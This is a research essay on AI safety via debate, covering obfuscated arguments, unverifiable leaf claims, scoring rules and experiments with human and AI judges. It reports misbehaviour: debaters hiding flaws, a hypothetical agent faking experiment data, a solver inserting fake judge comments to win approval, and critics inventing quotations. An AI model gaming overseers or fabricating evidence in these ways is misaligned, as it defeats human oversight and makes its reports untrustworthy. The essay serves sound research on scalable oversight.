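The reader who asked about other experts suggested debating the argument itself, with the honest debater trying to show that it was built to hide a flaw. Barnes and Christiano regarded this as the obvious next step but expected the honest debater to struggle. The debater's suspicion might rest on a hunch that the judge cannot share, like the physicist's about which approach will get messy.

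The honest debater wants to show that if their argument had a flaw, the opponent could easily find it. The opponent's failure to find one would then be evidence for the argument. But a flaw might not be easy to find, or the honest debater may not know whether it would be. Even a debater who knows it would be may be unable to convince the judge.

Better scoring helps only a little. Barnes and Christiano had the debaters give probabilities, and noticed that picking the better answer as the winner would reward exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time. They therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they state honest probabilities.

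Suppose such a rule is applied to the tree with 1,024 leaves, and each debater scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what turns out to be true. The honest debater says that any given leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, and the liar says one in a million. Each time the leaf is true, the liar gains 0.0014 points relative to the honest debater. When it is false, the liar loses 9.9. Over 1,024 debates, the liar can expect to gain about 1.4 points and lose 9.9, so the honest debater scores higher on average. But training would need about a thousand debates to encounter the false leaf once, and about a million if the liar used twenty splits.

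### Why the guarantee shrinks to MA

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could vouch for an enormous claim tree by exploring a small part of it. The PSPACE and NEXP theorems assume debaters with unlimited computation. Nobody expected real AI systems to have that, but they might have had compact ways of representing a problem, which they could use to work out where to look in the tree. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a randomised checker can verify.

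In practice, this means the whole argument has to be short enough for a debater to write down. If there is enough computation to check so many steps that a hidden flaw would probably turn up, there is also enough for the debaters to write out their arguments in full and for a model trained to imitate a human judge to read them. Debate could still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, but not arguments vastly longer than anything the debaters could search.

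Barnes and Christiano also consider arguments so robust that they fail only if many of their steps are wrong. If such an argument fails, a random check has a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. But they believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by an argument that is either small enough or robust enough.

The limit matters most when an AI system knows more than it can explain. It may have learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly, while every argument a person could follow is long and structured very differently from those concepts. The system's expertise then doesn't help it find a flaw in such an argument. Similarly, Alice can quickly test whether a number is prime but can't say which range contains the factor.

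Barnes and Christiano admitted that complaining about a restriction to MA "might seem rather academic", but said the problem had caused serious trouble in their experiments with people. They thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer through debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later pursued the first option with prover-estimator debate, in which a debater assigns probabilities to subclaims instead of having to find the false one.

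### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 experiments, and infer that training is likely to lead debaters towards it in some settings. In the largest later experiment with human debaters, however, Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters argued over questions about short stories that the judge could not read, and they attributed only 4% of wrong verdicts to a confusing debate.

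Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote the story and let judges ask questions, neither of which Barnes and Christiano's debates allowed. Michael and colleagues were also testing whether debate could be useful, whereas Barnes and Christiano deliberately used tricky puzzles to look for its limits.

The stories probably matter even more, because they averaged about 28,000 characters and an honest debater who suspected a false claim could reread the passage and find the sentence that refuted it. It is hard for a liar to hide a flaw from an opponent who has the same text. The result is therefore good evidence that obfuscation is not a problem in debates over short documents, but weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. Michael and colleagues also warned that their dishonest debaters might have missed strong strategies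 or given up too easily.

Irving and Barnes discussed the question in 2025, in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Irving thought the experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that this had discouraged researchers from studying it in detail. If so, the lack of obfuscated arguments in later studies is weak evidence of how common they would be among capable AI systems.

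Barnes also expressed less confidence in the 2020 findings than the original post did. Barnes wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any claim would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have used the wrong tactics. With several independent lines of evidence, they might have built arguments that could survive one bad step. Barnes still thought it easy to find cases where no compact, sturdy argument exists, such as unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate without being shown any translated texts. It is not known how rare such cases are.

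More recent experiments have not settled the matter, because they were designed to answer other questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems while a critic argued that its solutions were wrong. Debate raised the model's best accuracy by about two percentage points and made it slower to learn tricks that fooled the judge. But the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers did not measure whether the critic had found the actual mistake. Early in the project, critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers imposed a word limit. That was a weakness in the judge, and it does not show that the critics' opponents could not find the errors in the critics' arguments.

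In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used code, logic and mathematics problems and found that debate beat a single adviser once the judge was capable enough. The 2026 post *debate with self play best of n optimization* tested coding, puzzles and formal proofs, and left harder-to-verify tasks for later. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* focused on what judges believed beforehand. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train a version of prover-estimator debate, but with a very small model and on reading-comprehension questions, where flaws are comparatively easy to find.

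None of these experiments was designed to give an honest debater an argument that it knew was wrong but whose flaw it could not find. Irving said in 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments and to support more experiments with people. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Barnes argued that studies that aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap and shallow ones.

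## How to tell the two failures apart

A debate that ends in an unverifiable leaf claim can look much like one that contains an obfuscated argument. In both, the honest debater says the opponent is wrong but can't prove it, and the judge has no good reason to pick either side. The two failures need different fixes, though. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw, so giving the judge more evidence won't expose it. If the judge lacks the evidence to check a leaf claim, more computation for the debaters won't supply that evidence.

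### Who knows what

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the difference precise with two oracles. One stands for the judge, and the other for the shortcuts the debaters have learned. Given a claim, each oracle answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in one step. The debaters' oracle can answer "yes" or "no" to every claim the judge's oracle can, and usually to many more.

The table below applies the model to the sealed letter, which says 40, and to the debate about whether N, the product of two secret 300-digit primes, is prime.

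| Claim | Debaters' oracle | Judge's oracle |
|---|---|---|
| The letter says 60 | No | I don't know |
| N is prime | No | I don't know |
| N has no factor in the lower range | I don't know | I don't know |
| 1,000,003 does not divide N | Yes | Yes |

The debaters know that the claim about the letter is false, but the judge doesn't, and the claim has no supporting subclaims or evidence that the judge could examine.

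In the factoring debate, the debaters know the answer at the top of the tree and could settle any given leaf claim. They can't settle the claims in between, which Alice would have to do to choose the right path.

The model can also be used to count the steps a debate takes. Suppose the debaters can answer a question in 1,000 steps using their shortcuts, and spelling out any one of those steps for the judge takes another 1,000. Writing out everything takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, one debater writes the first 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the debater spells out only that one, for a total of 2,000. With four levels instead of two, the total is 4,000 steps instead of a trillion. But the opponent has to pick the right step. If the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know" for all of the first 1,000, the total goes back up to a million.

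Under the model's assumptions, someone can always expand what a debater knows into claims the judge can rule on, so unverifiable leaf claims cannot arise. The post acknowledges that there may be "no hope of doing anything interesting" when the debaters' oracle is much more powerful than the judge's, and it sets those cases aside. A proof within the model can therefore show that a set of debate rules withstands obfuscated arguments, but not that the rules would help with the sealed letter.

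### Four tests

Four questions separate the failures:

| Question | Unverifiable leaf claim | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Does either debater know which claim is false? | Yes | No |
| Would it help if the judge ruled correctly on every leaf claim the debate reached? | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Would it help if the debaters had unlimited computation? | Not if the judge lacks evidence; perhaps if the judge lacks expertise | Yes |
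| Would it help if the judge could read the whole argument? | No | Yes |

A judge who somehow always ruled correctly would settle the dispute over the letter at once, but would help little in the factoring debate, because that debate almost always ends at a true leaf claim. With unlimited computation, Alice could factor N and go straight to the false leaf claim, but she would be no better at proving what the letter says. A judge who could read all 10³⁰⁰ leaf claims about N would find the false one, but reading everything Alice and Bob say about the letter would not help the judge decide who is right.

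Some of these tests are thought experiments, so a researcher with a real failed debate can't run them all. Asking the debaters what they know is unreliable, because a liar can pretend. But if the researcher already knows the right answer, the honest debater's probabilities are informative. Barnes and Christiano asked debaters to give a probability for each of an opponent's claims, assuming the earlier ones were true. Suppose the liar makes two claims that can't both be true, and the honest debater doesn't know which is false. The honest debater should give the first claim 50%, and the second 0% if the first is true. A debater who knew the second claim was false would give the first nearly 100%.

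Another test is to vary how much computation each side gets. A reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak forms of obfuscation are common in tasks such as finding the best of many options. A debater offers the best option found so far, knowing that a longer search might find a better one. An opponent with a larger budget could do that search, so a researcher can give each side the larger budget in turn and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, computation is at least part of the problem.

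If the verdict doesn't change, either failure could still be the cause. Extra computation wouldn't help with the sealed letter, and no realistic amount would be enough to factor N. A researcher who knows whether the leaf claims are true can then rule on them in the judge's place. If the liar stops winning, the leaf claims were the problem.

### A flaw that only the liar can see

The table leaves out the case where the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is but the honest debater doesn't, which a commenter called Gurkenglas raised under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* has a historical example from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. Moses never held elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State and gained enormous power from a few key phrases in them. The legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not realise how much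 power they gave him.

Moses knew exactly which phrases in his bills mattered, so the bills were not obfuscated arguments. The phrases were not unverifiable leaf claims either. A legislator could have understood them if a good enough lawyer had pointed them out, so the remedy is an opponent as skilled as Moses.

Irving replied to Gurkenglas that research on debate assumes the two debaters are the same model or similar ones. If one can also see the other's reasoning or context, Irving thinks the other shouldn't be able to hide anything. If one debater is much stronger, he expects it to find arguments that the weaker one can't defend against. So a researcher needs to check that the debaters were evenly matched before calling a failed debate a case of obfuscation.

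### How one failure becomes the other

The extended Church–Turing thesis is a theoretical justification for assuming that a judge can follow anything a debater knows, given enough steps. According to the thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A person's judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so in principle a person could work through whatever the AI system works out.

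A polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If a person needs n¹⁰⁰ steps where the AI system needs n, an answer that takes the system ten steps takes the person 10¹⁰⁰. Under the thesis, a claim that the judge cannot understand therefore becomes an argument that may be far too long to write down.

A claim that needs expertise can cause either failure, depending on where the debate stops. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned from millions of X-rays to recognise tumours at a glance, and Bob falsely says that a shadow is a tumour. If the debate stops there, Bob's claim is an unverifiable leaf claim, because the judge has to rule on it but can't assess it, even though Alice knows it is false.

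If the debate continues, Bob has to support the claim with statements about edges, densities and past patients, each simple enough for the judge to check against records. Alice can still see that the shadow is harmless, but she doesn't recognise tumours by going through statements like these. If there are ten thousand of them, she may not know which one is false, and Bob may not know either. The debaters have then replaced a leaf claim the judge couldn't check with an obfuscated argument.

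Debate can settle a question like this only if, at some depth, the judge can already check the claims and the debaters can still tell which ones are false. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described the favourable case as one where the debate "mirrors the structure of the debaters' understanding". In a proof that a primality test works, for example, mathematical concepts let the debaters see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. They have no such concepts for judging whether a range of numbers contains a factor of N. For knowledge learned from examples, there may be no such depth. UK AISI warns that turning this knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require very large trees.

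An obfuscated argument can also lead to an unverifiable leaf claim. If Alice gives up looking for Bob's false statement and argues instead that his whole approach is suspicious, the debate ends with the claim that Bob's argument hides a flaw. Alice may know from long experience that this is true, but the judge can't check it.

### Facts that no argument can replace

Contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, do not convert in this way. Examples are the number in the letter and the version of the library on the customer's server. Working through a debater's reasoning more slowly doesn't help the judge, because that reasoning began with reading the letter, which the judge can't do. The judge needs the letter itself or other evidence of its contents.

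Formal work tends to leave this problem out. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules for prover-estimator debate, everyone has the same input, so the rules don't cover documents that only the debaters have read.

Barnes and Christiano had to deal with contingent facts on a small scale. Their physics puzzles were sometimes ambiguous, and knowing physics doesn't reveal what the writer of a question meant. To keep debates from turning into arguments about wording, they added a "question-definer", a person the debaters could ask what the question meant. The definer knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer to the puzzle. The team supplied the missing fact from a source that everyone trusted instead of asking for a longer argument.

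### Mixed cases

Real debates are often harder to classify. Barnes and Christiano published an honest claim tree for a puzzle called "Three bergs". A note beside it says that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on point 9. The tree's writer had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support that point. To recover, the honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

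As it stands, point 9 is an unverifiable leaf claim, because the honest debater knows the answer and a judge with the right quotation could rule on it. But more thought would also have helped, since the debater could have looked for a quotation beforehand or planned the argument about forces from the start. This is why the table has "perhaps" for claims that need expertise. However, the argument about forces would add steps to a tree that already had more than 20 points and had reached a leaf in only one branch, and each added step could contain a hidden flaw.

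Leaf claims that the judge can almost check are harder still. In the honest physics trees, the debaters' probabilities for a leaf claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. This high threshold comes from the logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9% and the liar gives it 96%. The honest debater scores 0.06 points more than the liar if the claim is true, but 5.3 points less if it is false. The judge must therefore be more than 98.9% sure that the claim is true to expect the honest debater to score higher.

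The two-oracle model can't describe a judge who is 97% sure, because its oracles answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". By the tests in the table, this judge's uncertainty is a problem with leaf claims. The honest debater knows the claim is true, and a judge who could tell 99.9% from 96% would rule correctly. Reading the whole argument wouldn't help, because a judge who is 97% sure of each of 30 independent claims is only about 40% sure that they are all true.

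Such small differences matter because the argument is long. In a one-step argument, it would hardly matter whether the judge was 96% or 99.9% sure. But if a liar concedes 96% on each of 30 steps, the probability of the conclusion falls to 29%. Giving the judge better information about each leaf claim would solve the problem, as would using an argument that didn't need all 30 to be true.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI proposed a dataset in 2025 that also combines the two failures. The debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so the judge would have to decide which proof seemed more natural for a textbook. Pfau wanted to measure how often debaters can find arguments that survive small errors.

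Which proof a textbook uses is a contingent fact, though, and the judge could settle it by opening the book. If honest debaters often lost, it might be because they had no sturdy argument to offer or because the judge couldn't see the page. Comparing the results with those of a judge who saw part of the proof would help separate the two explanations.

### What the judge does when nothing is settled

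Judges need a rule for disputes they can't resolve, and debate loses either soundness or completeness depending on the rule. Suppose a judge faces 100 long arguments, 70 sound and 30 obfuscated, and can't tell which are which. Accepting every argument in which nobody has found a flaw lets 30 false answers win, while rejecting them all makes 70 true answers lose. Tossing a coin for each would let about 15 false answers win and make about 35 true ones lose.

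The same choice arises with unverifiable leaf claims, such as the claim about the sealed letter.

A judge that rejects an argument must also decline to answer the question. If the judge rejected Alice's argument for "yes" and then declared "no" correct, a liar could win with "no" just by casting doubt on a sound argument. UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as giving no answer when an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes it safe for every question but useful only for some.

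Under the usual rules of debate, a debater who can't find a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. In the paper version of its safety case sketch, UK AISI says a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw, but in the forum post version it calls obfuscated arguments a winning strategy. Both can be right, depending on whether the honest debater also presents an argument. If both debaters present one, the result is a draw, because the honest argument has no flaw and the flaw in the dishonest one is too well hidden to find. If only the dishonest debater presents one, the honest debater loses.

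One reason to reject doubtful arguments is that training changes which arguments debaters make. Accepting them rewards debaters for making more. If they lose on average, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to steer debaters towards sturdier arguments wherever they can find them. But where no sturdier argument exists, debate fails to establish the true answer even if both debaters know it.

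Barnes and Pfau discussed this trade-off in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes wrote that prover-estimator debate shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau asked whether this was because Barnes already knew that obfuscated arguments threatened only completeness. "I was always thinking this was a completeness problem," Barnes replied. The 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it did not rule out that a judge could stay sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes added that the new rules did not solve the examples in that post.

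Barnes hoped for rules for recognising when debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. A judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments that a cautious judge now has to reject. One attempt at this uses planted test questions whose answers one debater already knows. But Barnes noted that even such rules would not reveal everything a model knows, because it may know things for which it has no argument that a person could understand. Those things would remain unverifiable leaf claims.

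### Two assumptions in a safety case

The structure of UK AISI's safety case sketch shows why "no obfuscated arguments" and "good human input" are separate assumptions. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary process, M, that would take far too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every path. To show that debate training produces correct answers, a developer has to defend two claims: that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

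An obfuscated argument makes debate differ from M, because M would reach the false leaf claim and the debate probably wouldn't. Bad rulings on leaf claims make M itself wrong, so the debate could match M perfectly and repeat its mistakes. A safety case must therefore address the table's question about reading the whole argument.

The two assumptions also need different kinds of evidence. UK AISI asks for a mathematical proof that debate matches M. It suggests testing whether the judges are good enough by running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human rulings with known answers. People may judge less well in fields where nobody can check their rulings. The simulated judges also have to copy human judgement accurately. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case.

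Because M's judges see only leaf claims, a liar could fool them by using a word in different senses in different parts of the tree, as in the debate about the iceberg's displacement. Every leaf claim could then be true even though the conclusion is false. A single judge who read the whole tree might notice the switch, so when we ask about reading the whole argument, we have to assume one reader who can compare its parts.

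Unverifiable leaf claims fit only partly under "good human input", because a judge with good research taste and no biases could still lack the evidence to assess them. The sketch discusses judges mainly in terms of systematic errors, such as cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. It separately discusses truths that a system can know only from having seen many examples, and notes that research taste may be hard to defend step by step.

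The sketch's scenario shows how that could happen. An AI agent runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. UK AISI considers the danger that the agent will fake its data. Suppose two debaters later disagree about whether an experiment's accuracy was 71% or 74%. M could write out every argument for either number and put them all to unbiased judges, and it might still get the answer wrong unless someone had saved the logs before the reset.

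## Giving the judge evidence about leaf claims

If the developers had saved the logs before resetting the datacentre, a debater could settle whether the figure was 71% or 74% by showing the judge the relevant line. The judge would need to know that the line was genuine, but would not need to understand the experiment or read the rest of the logs. Most remedies for unverifiable leaf claims work this way: the debaters choose what the judge sees, and something outside their control guarantees that it is genuine.

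### True pixels, chosen by a liar

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the rules guaranteed that the evidence was genuine, because a debater could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change their colour. Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the judge saw four pixels instead of six. The judge identified 48.2% of the digits from four random pixels, and the honest side won 85.2% of the time when the pixels were chosen in debate.

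Those results also depended on the liar having to name a false digit at the start. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule, so that the liar won if the judge favoured any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate fell to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. True pixels can still mislead the judge because a stroke that fits a 7 may fit a 9 just as well, and a liar who has not committed to a digit can switch to whichever wrong one the revealed pixels suggest.

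The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether one AI system choosing pixels alone would have done as well as two opponents. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later rerun that includes this comparison. The judge sees four of an image's 36 cells. In debate, two agents take turns choosing the cells, while in "consultancy" a single agent names what the image shows and chooses all four.

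The experimenters first trained a judge on random cells and then held it fixed. As the consultant searched harder for persuasive cells, its answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%. Debaters' answers stayed about as accurate however hard they searched. But debate at its best beat a consultant with no skill at choosing cells by at most 2.9%. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped the other debater from exploiting the judge. When the experimenters trained judges on cells that agents had chosen in order to win, consultancy did about as well as debate. In one version with digits, consultancy did better, at 95.8% against 92.3% for the best form of debate.

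This is a toy problem in which the judge can already learn a good deal from four random cells. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit in 2018 came from the genuine evidence itself, and that a judge who has learned how self-interested agents select evidence may need an opponent less.

### Quotations from a hidden text

Michael and colleagues used sentences as evidence instead of pixels. Their debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software checked each quotation against the story and highlighted it, so the judge knew that the words were in the story. Because the stories were fiction, judges could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge.

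The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer, and paid a small penalty in points for every extra round. In the consultancy condition, the judge talked to one expert, who had twice the space per turn and was arguing for the wrong answer half of the time. The team also ran both conditions with GPT-4, then a leading AI model, in place of the human experts. These were the judges' accuracies:

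| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The ten-point gap between the human conditions was statistically significant, but the gap between the GPT-4 conditions was not. Because some questions were faulty, the researchers estimated the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

Human consultants showed judges more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but their judges still did worse. A dishonest consultant can quote accurately and leave out the passage that matters, while in a debate the opponent can quote it. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Even so, in 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence available. GPT-4 was much worse at using evidence, and about a third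 of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

A year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) again hid the text from the judge and let AI models debate. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

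Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and evidence from a hidden story is unusually easy for debaters to supply. Elasky points out that debate's advantage shrank in experiments where the judge could read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the passage and found that one or two turns of debate did not significantly help. Michael and colleagues suspected that those judges had learned more from skimming than from the debaters.

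### Claims that no quotation settles

Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned ship, and the reason isn't in the story. Alice quotes a line in which the captain's hands shake, and Bob quotes one in which the captain counts the lifeboats. Both quotations are genuine, so the leaf claim is now about what they imply. The judge has to decide it from general knowledge of how people behave.

Michael and colleagues found a few cases like this among the wrong verdicts in human debates. In 4% of the wrong verdicts, the right answer required a large inference beyond the text, and in 8% it depended on a slight difference in meaning. Debaters also rated about one question in ten as completely arguable. For those, the judge had to work out what the question's writer had in mind, which is not a fact about the story.

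Most adults can judge a captain's motives reasonably well. Certifying an X-ray, though, would not help an untrained judge to read it.

Certifying a quotation also guarantees only that the words are in the document. That is enough in a debate about a story, because whatever the story says is true in the story, but a laboratory report or a newspaper can be wrong even when a debater quotes it accurately.

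Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved to real-world questions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They gave GPT-4o, which argued both sides, reference sources to cite. A judge reading a citation has to trust both the source and the debater's account of it. The human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after. With a single consultant who was wrong half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

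The improvement of about seven points is modest, partly because Rahman and colleagues chose judges with strong views, whereas the judges in the story experiments began with no opinion. Half of Rahman's judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

### Not knowing and being wrong

A judge who has no idea about a leaf claim needs evidence. A judge who is confidently wrong needs much more of it, even when reasoning perfectly. Suppose again that the engineer's letter says 40, and that each sign favours the truth by 4 to 1, as the posted limit on the bridge did. Here is how far independent signs move two judges:

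| Independent signs seen | Judge who began undecided | Judge who began 95% sure of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| One | 80% | 17% |
| Two | 94% | 46% |
| Three | 98% | 77% |

Each entry is the probability a judge gives to 40. After two signs, the first judge is nearly certain, but the second still sides with the liar.

People often misjudge an argument because they go by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. Irving and colleagues worried about this in 2018. They noticed that an honest argument may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Neither debater then has a reason to dispute the premise, so the debate may never reach it. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to those who judge well, and training judges, but said experiments would have to show whether any of this was enough.

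Rahman and colleagues' results fit the table. Among judges who started out wrong with low confidence, 61.5% changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with a third of those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. Debate was better than consultancy at protecting judges who were already right. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

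A judge's own knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports a reanalysis of earlier work in which simple ways of overseeing AI models seemed effective. The human evaluators probably knew things the models did not, an advantage that disappears as models improve.

### Errors that judges share

If three judges each make mistakes 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help if they all make mistakes on the same questions. These shared mistakes are systematic errors, which a debater can learn to exploit.

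*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving, proposes changing the rules of debate to tolerate a limited number of systematic errors by the human judge. Irving treats the judge as an oracle, H, and assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

In the proposed debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob first chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other. This lets an honest Bob correct the judge's mistakes, but Alice has to prepare for a dishonest Bob who replaces correct answers with wrong ones. If both have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds despite errors in any set of that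 size.

Suppose ε is 1% and Alice has three separate lines of evidence for the bridge's weight limit, each depending on questions that make up 0.5% of the distribution. Bob can replace the judge's answers for two of them, but the third still establishes her claim. If her only evidence is a photograph of the sign, Bob can replace the judge's answer about it and win, even if the photograph is genuine. The rule achieves soundness by giving up true answers that have little supporting evidence.

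Bob's set is far too long to write down, so Irving uses saved copies, as in cross-examination. A copy of Bob from the start of the debate, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps the decisions consistent, and testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether it rejects too many.

The harder problem is choosing μ. It could be the distribution of questions people ordinarily meet or the distribution of leaf claims that trained debaters put to the judge, and these may be very different. For example, suppose people answer 99% of a million ordinary questions correctly. If training leads debaters to bring the judge only the 10,000 questions that people get wrong, the judge will be wrong about every leaf claim.

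Other researchers expect training to push in this direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds a similar weakness in AI judges. When they have no reference answer to compare with, their verdict on an answer they are shown does not reliably track whether it is correct.

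Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, because the questions are in the transcripts. They still have to assume that people answer them correctly, and often nobody has the right answers to test this against. One reader of the post asked how to choose ε in that case. A reply suggested raising it until the debates stop producing useful work, then lowering it a little. That finds the largest ε at which debates are still useful, but does not show that judges' real error rate is below it.

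The same reader raised a more basic objection, using the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The judge in this debate can answer such questions about any program. Only a tiny fraction of those questions bear on this program, so Bob could replace every relevant answer and leave Alice with nothing to argue from. Independent lines of evidence protect Alice only if together they draw on more of the distribution than Bob can replace.

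### Judges who can see everything

Several experiments published in 2026 gave an AI judge the whole problem and the whole proposed solution. These judges were not missing evidence, so their mistakes came from lacking reasoning ability or not using the ability they had.

The judge in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues was one of Google DeepMind's smaller models, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. When the researchers trained a stronger model solely to get this judge's approval, the model learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

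A critic slowed this down and improved the model's best accuracy by a little under half as much as training on the true answers did. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. Software that certified quotations, like that of Michael and colleagues, would have exposed the invented quotations but not the invented flaws in the algebra. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly to the level that the stronger judge reached with a single critique.

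In another test, the team trained the critic using the true answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or was inconsistent. The critic could in effect tell whether the solution was right, and the judge had all the same information, but the judge still could not reliably check the claim.

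Kenton and colleagues write on Google DeepMind's blog that they can accept a critic that lies because they keep only the solver's first answer once training ends, so the critic matters only for the pressure it puts on the solver. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They were less happy with the critic's use of capital letters and its warnings of "catastrophic" flaws, and noted that the word limit needed to restrain the critic may also exclude real objections that take longer to explain.

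Wells and colleagues (2026) ran similar reinforcement learning on debates about easier mathematics problems, again with a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. These findings are compatible because a judge that rejects far too many solutions may still reject bad ones more often than good ones, and that difference is enough to train on. But such a judge's verdict on any single solution would be weak evidence of whether it is correct. Here too, the judge lacked sufficient reasoning ability.

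Elasky and colleagues always let the judge see the problem and the answer, but the benefit of adding a critic varied with the models' capability. For their more capable pairs of models, a critic raised the judge's accuracy over consultancy by about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles and 7.6 on code. For the weakest pair, it made no significant difference. That pair's judge made elementary arithmetic mistakes even when it checked the critic's argument.

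Even a capable judge leaned heavily on the critic. In one of the pairs that benefited on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it got right, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of the gain probably came from the judge rubber-stamping the critic's better judgement. Deferring to the critic works while the critic is honest, and in these experiments it had no reason to be dishonest because it could choose whether to agree with the solution. Julian Michael objected in the comments that this was not really debate and sounded more like a grader with extra help.

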